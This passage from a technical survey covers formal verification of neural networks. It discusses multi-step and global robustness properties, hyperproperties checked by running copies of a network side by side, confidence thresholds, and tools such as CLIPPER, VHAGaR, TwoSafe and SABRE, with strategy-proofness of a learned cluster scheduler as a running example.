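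A multi-step proof depends on a model of how the system responds to each decision. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a case where this model was wrong. In the written specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, "brake" only lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. The specification's safety guarantees therefore did not apply to the simulator in that configuration.

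### Multi-step verification since vegas

Most tools still check one decision at a time. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists only three multi-step methods in its main comparison. It describes scalability as the main obstacle for these methods and notes that the field has no standard multi-step benchmarks for learned policies.

Research on physical control systems has reached longer horizons. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) unroll a controller and the system it controls into one graph, then apply bound propagation and branch and bound to the whole graph. Their tool, CLIPPER, can keep more or less information between steps. By default, it encloses the possible states after each step in a box and starts the next step from that box. If this is too imprecise, it bounds later states by linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances, which preserves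 the connections between steps.

Bounds over several steps can be much looser when they ignore how the variables are related. Suppose each step replaces two numbers a and b with a + b and a − b. After two steps they are 2a and 2b, so if both start in [−1, 1], they end in [−2, 2]. Boxes, which bound each number separately, give [−2, 2] after the first step and [−4, 4] after the second, because they allow combinations of a + b and a − b that no starting point produces.

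Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. It proved six of the eight properties that hold. For the four that don't hold, it computed the set of reachable states, which brings the reported total to 10 solved problems. On a 50-step vehicle problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 seconds for an earlier tool based on mixed-integer programming. CORA, which uses more flexible shapes than boxes, took 13 seconds.

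These systems have two to 12 state variables, which change smoothly with the controller's output. A scheduler's choice instead removes or changes stages, so different choices lead to different graphs. CLIPPER's bounds might make each query in vegas faster, but the verifier would probably still have to enumerate the traces.

Other methods try to avoid a fixed horizon. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes *k-induction*, in which the verifier first proves the property for the first k steps. It then proves that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, from any starting state, it also holds at the next step. Together these prove the property for every step. This suits a requirement such as "the sending rate never exceeds the limit", but not "job A is not picked", because A has to run eventually. An unbounded version of strategy-proofness would need to compare A's position in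 the queue with its position under honest reports.

A *barrier certificate* also turns a long-run property into a single-step check. It is a function of the state that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. If no step can take it from zero or below to a positive value, the system never reaches an unsafe state. The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to use α,β-CROWN to verify certificates that are themselves neural networks. According to the survey, this approach only moves the difficulty to finding a certificate and then verifying it over all the relevant states.

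Zangooei and colleagues avoid unrolling by proving a single-step property over a wide range of inputs. The proof then applies at every step whose inputs stay within that range, however the system got there. But the range may include inputs that never occur. For example, Pensieve, a controller that chooses video quality, receives measurements from the last eight video segments, and these measurements depend partly on its earlier choices. A counterexample may therefore combine measurements that no real session would produce. The user then has to narrow the range and rerun the verifier.

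## Local and global properties

Most of the proofs described so far concern *local properties*, which cover the inputs around one concrete case, such as a photograph or a particular set of jobs in a cluster. A *global property* has to hold for every input in the network's domain.

### What a local proof covers

Robustness has a version of each kind. Let D be the domain, class(x) the label with the highest score on input x, and ‖x − x′‖ the largest difference between corresponding input numbers. The two versions are:

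- Local robustness at a fixed input x0: for every x in D, if ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x0).
- Global robustness: for every x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′).

In the local version, x0 is a constant, so the verifier can find its label by running the network once. In the global version, both inputs are variables.

A local proof covers infinitely many inputs, but it doesn't apply to an input just outside its region, which is usually a tiny part of the domain. With five inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.02, it takes about 9.8 million regions to cover the domain, and for a 784-pixel image it takes about 10^1096. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) points out that proofs for a sample of regions don't imply anything about the others.

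A local region can also be large. Single-step strategy-proofness covers cases where a user overstates the work in job A by a factor of 20, but it is still a local property because the true workload, the dependency graph and other users' jobs are fixed. If a stage in another user's job has 11 tasks instead of 10, the proof no longer applies.

### Proof rates over selected states

Wu and colleagues tested vegas on deliberately hard cases, in which the two leading jobs had similar scores and the second job's owner was the one lying. They drew these cases from simulations with 25 random seeds for each cluster size. Because the starting points were chosen this way, the proof rate over them does not apply to the scheduler in general.

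The paper counts violations in 20 of the 298 cases, or 6.7%. If only one decision in ten had such close scores, and the second job's owner never gained by lying in the others, the rate over all decisions would be 0.67%. But the share of states in which at least one owner can gain might be higher than 6.7%, because each case tests only one liar. With ten jobs, eight other owners could also lie. The 298 states also come from at most 50 simulation runs, so many share most of their jobs and are weaker evidence than 298 independent states would be.

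To estimate how often the property fails, researchers would have to draw states at random from a realistic workload and check every possible liar in each. If they proved the property for all of 298 independently drawn states, they could say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1% of states. This would be a statistical estimate based on local proofs, and it would depend on the workload staying the same.

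### Strategy-proofness for arbitrary honest reports

Wu and colleagues also define a global version of strategy-proofness, in which the graph stays fixed but the honest features X can vary. Let c be the stage that the scheduler picks when everyone is honest, from a job other than A. As before, d and t are the true durations and task counts, p is a score, and a prime marks a value after the lie. The precondition becomes:

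φ_in(X) ∧ ⋀_{i≠c} (p_c ≥ p_i) ∧ ⋀_{i∈A} (d_i ≤ d′_i ≤ α_d·d_i ∧ t_i ≤ t′_i ≤ α_t·t_i ∧ d′_i / t′_i ≥ d_i / t_i)

The postcondition is still that no stage of A beats all the stages of the other jobs. The new constraint is p_c ≥ p_i, which makes c the honest choice. The honest scores are known numbers in the local version but depend on X here, so the verifier needs one copy of the network for the honest reports and another for the false ones.

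Two copies double the size of the encoding. For ten jobs, the median number of activations would rise from 10,997 to about 22,000. If each copy has k undecided activations, an exact search may have to cover 2^(2k) cases, the square of the number for one copy. The increase could be smaller, because a lie about A leaves the embeddings of all other jobs unchanged, so the two copies could share them. Wu and colleagues did not run the global check, so how much computation it needs is unknown.

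The number of disjuncts also grows, because a full guarantee has to cover every possible honest choice c and every possible liar. With four ready stages in A and six in the other jobs, the local property has four disjuncts. The global property has 24 for this liar alone, one for each pair of an honest winner outside A and a dishonest winner inside A.

The last inequality in the precondition causes a separate problem. It is linear when d_i and t_i are constants, but when they vary it becomes d′_i·t_i ≥ d_i·t′_i, which multiplies variables and so can't be part of a linear program. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing it with a linear over-approximation, which may allow lies that the original rule forbids. Suppose the true duration is between 50 and 100 seconds and the true number of tasks is between 5 and 10, so the true average is at least 5 seconds. The linear rule d′_i ≥ 5t′_i is then sound.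 But it lets the owner of a stage with 5 tasks and 100 seconds of work report 20 tasks and 100 seconds, which lowers the average from 20 seconds to 5. The original rule forbids this report, so a violation that relies on it would be spurious.

Wu and colleagues left global verification to future work. The methods in the rest of this section come mainly from research on classifiers and controllers, where global verification also requires two copies of the network.

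### Turning several runs into one network

A requirement that compares several runs of a network is a *hyperproperty*. Its counterexample is a group of inputs, since no single run shows a violation. *Self-composition* reduces a hyperproperty to an ordinary property by placing copies of the network side by side and treating them as one larger network.

An ordinary verifier may not accept a constraint such as "x and x′ must be close together". Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, express such constraints as two small auxiliary networks:

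1. The verifier chooses a list of numbers w from a box.
2. The input network turns w into the inputs to be compared, for instance x and x′.
3. A separate copy of the original network processes each input.
4. The output network combines the inputs and outputs into one number, which is zero or positive exactly when the requirement holds.

The verifier then checks whether any w in the box makes this number negative. The auxiliary networks describe the constraints exactly because their designers build them by hand instead of training them.

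To limit how much the outputs may change, w can contain an input x and a shift τ whose entries lie between −ε and ε. The input network produces x and x + τ, clipping the latter to the domain. If δ is the largest allowed change in any output, the output network computes

δ − max over j of |y_j − y′_j|

Another example is monotonicity, which may require that an output never rise when a particular input rises. The input network receives two values for this input and passes the smaller one to the first copy and the larger one to the second. The output network subtracts the second copy's output from the first's. Boetius and Leue translate more complicated formulas into maxima and minima, as in the max and min layers described earlier.

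Verifying some hyperproperties requires more than two copies of the network. For example, one fairness requirement is that a person get the same decision for every value of a sensitive attribute. If the attribute has five values, the composed network contains five copies.

The reduction is exact, so a verifier that is sound and complete for the composed network is also sound and complete for the hyperproperty. Boetius and Leue suggest α,β-CROWN because it accepts networks with arbitrary branching, but they report no experiments. The method could also generate most of the lies in global strategy-proofness, by clipping a free number to the range from d_i to α_d·d_i. The rule about the average task duration would still require multiplying two variables, which ReLUs can't do exactly.

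### Why useful classifiers fail the simple definition

The simple form of global robustness is false for a useful image classifier, so no verifier could prove it, even with unlimited computation. Suppose that the classifier labels input a "cat" and input b "dog". If we move from a to b in a straight line, in steps no longer than ε, at least one step must start and end at inputs with different labels. Those two inputs are within ε of each other, so they violate global robustness.

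The argument works for any ε above zero, however well the network was trained. It requires only that the domain contain the line between a and b, as it does when every pixel can take any value in a range. A classifier satisfies the simple definition on such a domain only if it gives every input the same label.

The argument doesn't always apply to categorical inputs, because there may be no small steps between their values. Some earlier work on fairness therefore divided the domain by categorical features and compared only inputs within the same part. This doesn't help when changing the continuous inputs alone can change the label.

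One alternative is to limit the change in the scores instead of the label, as in the example with δ. This suits a controller, whose output might be a steering angle. For a classifier, it doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because a small change in two nearly equal scores can still reverse their order.

Another approach is to let the network abstain. In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed an extra output that marks inputs near a decision boundary. Two nearby inputs then need the same label only if the network abstains on neither. The network computes bounds on how fast its scores can change, much like the relaxed top-K method described earlier, and certifies each answer as it gives it.

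The certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it has errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier implementations could certify answers that were not robust. Some used power iteration to estimate the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too small. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and verified its code.

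### Ignoring low-confidence answers

A third repair keeps the original outputs but requires robustness only where the network is confident. Classifiers commonly turn their scores z_1, …, z_n into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the *softmax* function:

softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n))

The confidence, conf(x), is the largest of these numbers. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require that

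‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ together imply class(x) = class(x′)

In the general definition, each input can have its own limit instead of a common ε. The threshold κ excludes the pairs at the boundary if the network has low confidence there.

The tool gives Marabou two copies of the network. Marabou has no constraint for "the labels differ", so the tool runs a separate query for each label that x might have. Marabou also doesn't support softmax, so the tool approximates it in two steps. With two outputs, a label's softmax value is a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−u)), of the difference between its score and the other label's score. With more outputs, the tool first approximates the combined effect of the other labels' scores by the largest of them. It then approximates the sigmoid with 35 straight segments.

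The error in the confidence is at most

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus a small term for the segments. This is 0 for two outputs, about 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To prove robustness above a threshold κ, the tool has to verify the approximate network above κ minus the error. With ten outputs, even a threshold of 0.99 would need a check at about 0.49, but the soundness proof requires the approximate confidence to exceed 0.5. Athavale and colleagues put the practical limit at two to five outputs.

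They tested networks with at most 50 neurons on four datasets about people. The German Credit network, which rates applicants as good or bad risks, had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 but was robust above 0.75, even for large differences between the inputs. A binary search found this threshold in 45 seconds. The networks for the other three datasets, which predict income, bar exam results and reoffending, were robust above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

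The same definition can express fairness by requiring x and x′ to differ in a sensitive attribute and nearly agree otherwise. The German Credit network passed for gender and age at a confidence threshold of 0.5, in about 10 seconds each. The reoffending network, trained on data from the COMPAS system used in US courts, failed for ethnicity, with one counterexample at a real confidence of 0.969. Athavale and colleagues proved it fair only for confidence above 0.999, which took almost three hours. Whether it is fair between those two values is unknown.

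If the threshold is so high that no input reaches it, the property holds trivially because it applies to no input. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searches for the lowest threshold at which networks built from logic gates are robust. These networks turn each numerical feature into several binary digits. When four or five digits of each feature could flip, no input in the two-class income task reached the threshold that the search returned, so the networks were robust only in this trivial sense.

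Thresholds are also hard to compare between networks. If a two-class network's scores differ by 1, its confidence is about 73%. Multiplying all its scores by ten changes no labels but raises this confidence to 99.995%. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore exclude the original network's answer but include the same answer from the scaled network.

### Finding the smallest threshold

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid softmax by measuring confidence as the margin between the highest and second-highest scores. For a chosen class and type of perturbation, their tool VHAGaR looks for the smallest margin δ such that no perturbation of that type can change the label of an input assigned to that class with a margin of at least δ.

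VHAGaR encodes the search as a mixed-integer program. Every successful attack gives a lower bound on the threshold, since the threshold must exclude the attacked input, and every proof gives an upper bound. The tool can therefore stop at any time and report the remaining gap, which is the range of thresholds where it's unknown whether the network is robust.

Besides small changes to every pixel, VHAGaR supports six changes to visible features, such as adjusting the brightness, moving the image or blacking out a patch. These can make the two copies of the network much easier to compare. If the patch covers a 3 × 3 square, a neuron in the first convolutional layer that receives no input from those nine pixels has the same value in both copies. VHAGaR uses such dependencies to shrink the search. It also searches for attacks that work on many inputs at once.

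In tests on image classifiers with a three-hour limit, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was about 131 times faster. Without the dependencies and the attacks, the mixed-integer search was about 79 times slower. In one example, the tools checked whether a black square in the centre of an image could turn a handwritten 2 into a 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold, while the plain mixed-integer search left a gap of 10.1 and Marabou left one of 86.6.

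This example allows only one wrong label, so it corresponds to a single disjunct. The user can repeat the search for each forbidden label and leave out harmless confusions, for instance allowing a dog to be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

VHAGaR's domain includes every possible image, most of which are noise. A network that is very confident about some meaningless pattern may therefore get a high threshold even if it is robust on all real photographs. Excluding meaningless images would require formally defining a meaningful one, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note is usually impossible.

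### Following the difference between two copies

The most recent methods gain precision by following how far apart the two runs can be. A small network from Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, is enough to show why. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2)

An ordinary zonotope places the output between 0 and 3. If the verifier bounds the two copies separately, it can only show that their outputs differ by at most 3, even when their inputs differ by at most 0.1. But the values entering each ReLU differ by at most 0.2 between the two copies, and a ReLU never increases a difference. The outputs therefore differ by at most 0.4, though the true maximum is 0.2.

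TwoSafe, a 2026 tool by Athavale and colleagues, propagates three linked zonotopes, one for each of the two runs and one for the difference between them. It also uses a weaker property, which requires equal labels only if the network is confident about *both* inputs. This property makes sense when a person reviews the low-confidence answers.

Suppose a two-class network has one input x, its two scores differ by 10x, and ε is 0.2. Under the 2024 definition, every confident input must be at least 0.2 from the boundary at x = 0, which requires a confidence threshold of about 0.88. Under the 2026 definition, confident inputs on opposite sides of the boundary only have to be at least 0.2 from each other. Each can be 0.1 from the boundary, so a threshold of about 0.73 is enough.

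TwoSafe can handle networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer or six layers of 50, and with up to 561 inputs. According to the paper, the 2024 method can handle at most 15 ReLUs. The paper's test cases include a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises a person's activity from wearable sensors. These networks are still small by the standards of local verification.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, add case splits on the sign of Δ, the difference between the inputs to the same ReLU in the two copies. The difference between the outputs lies between 0 and Δ if Δ is positive, and between Δ and 0 if it is negative. A linear relaxation that covers both cases is less precise. When Δ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, it allows the outputs to differ by 0.05 even at Δ = 0, where they must be equal. Splitting removes this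 error.

The tool SABRE estimates which split will tighten the final bound most. On 817 problems involving aircraft advisories, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, it solved more cases and took less time than methods that split individual neurons. SABRE is sound but incomplete. Even when it determines the sign of every Δ, it may not determine whether each ReLU is active, so some error remains. The property it verifies limits the change in one output but does not require the label to stay the same.

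### Wide input ranges and merged disjuncts

A global precondition also widens the ranges inside the network, and the error can grow with every layer. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* shows this with a toy network that warns pilots about short runways. All six inputs range from −1 to 1. With interval bounds, the largest upper limit rises from about 6 in the first hidden layer to 27, 162 and 1,054 in the next three. The property requires one output to exceed the other, but the bounds only place their difference between −6,171 and 5,000.

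Merging disjuncts adds further error. The three-output network that illustrated ARENA had both inputs between −1 and 1. The table gives lower bounds on y1 − y2 from the same calculation with inputs between −r and r. A proof requires a positive lower bound.

| r | True minimum | Before refinement | One refinement, y1 ≤ y2 alone | One refinement, labels merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | not needed | not needed |
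| 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.35 | −0.2 |

At r = 1.1, the property is still true, and one refinement per label is still enough to rule out the labels separately. The merged query now needs a second refinement, so it no longer takes fewer rounds than two separate queries.

Node abstraction in vegas has the same weakness. In the earlier example, stages v4 and v5 had embeddings of at most 3, v6 had an embedding of at least 3, and v1's score was 0.5·e6 + 0.2. With h(e) = 0.5e, v1 beat v4 and v5 by at least 0.2. Suppose varying the honest reports shifts all the embeddings together by up to 0.25 in either direction. v1's real lead doesn't shrink, because the shift cancels out. But the joined interval now reaches 3.25 while e6 can be as low as 2.75, so the abstract query allows v1 to lose by 0.05.

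The verifier can recover the proof by dividing the shifts into a negative and a positive half, each of which gives a lead of at least 0.075. If ten features vary independently and the verifier has to halve the range of each one, it needs 1,024 parts. A global proof then consists of many regional proofs that together cover the domain.

### One check for every graph

Varying the features still leaves the dependency graph fixed. Wu and colleagues point out that a verifier could cover all sets of jobs below a given size by checking every possible graph, since there are only finitely many. Stages have no fixed order, so two graphs count as the same if renaming the stages makes them identical. The number of different graphs without cycles grows very quickly:

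| Stages | Different dependency graphs |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31 |
| 5 | 302 |
| 6 | 5,984 |
| 7 | 243,668 |
| 8 | about 20 million |
| 9 | about 3.4 billion |

Jobs in the single-step tests averaged 9.2 stages. Five jobs with nine stages each could form about 4 × 10^45 combinations.

Real jobs cover only a small part of this variety. The test jobs had sparse graphs, averaging 8.5 dependencies for 9.2 stages, and a cluster may run the same few types of job every day. But if there were 20 known types, five waiting jobs could still form 42,504 combinations, and one machine would need about 295 days to check them all at ten minutes each. Jobs that have already finished some of their stages would add many more graphs.

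### Graphs of unlimited size

If there is no limit on the number of stages, checking one graph after another can find a violation but can't prove that none exists, because there are always more graphs to check. Sälzer and Lange (2023), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is *undecidable* for networks that classify whole graphs, when graph size is unlimited and node features are sufficiently expressive. This means that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and specification, whether some graph leads to a forbidden output.

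They also showed that the problem becomes decidable for networks that classify single nodes, if each node has a limited number of neighbours. As in the power-grid example, a fixed number of message-passing rounds keeps distant nodes from affecting the result. With three rounds and at most three neighbours per node, a prediction depends on at most 22 nodes. Those nodes can form only finitely many graphs, and an exact verifier can check each one.

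Like GNNV's shortcut, this argument doesn't apply to Decima, because of the cluster summary. Decima's messages also travel the whole length of a job instead of a fixed number of steps. The number of stages that can affect a score is therefore limited by the total number of stages, not by the number of neighbours.

No single procedure works for every network because the problem is undecidable, but there may still be a simple proof for a particular scheduler. For example, a first-in-first-out scheduler ignores the reported amount of work, no matter how many stages the cluster has.
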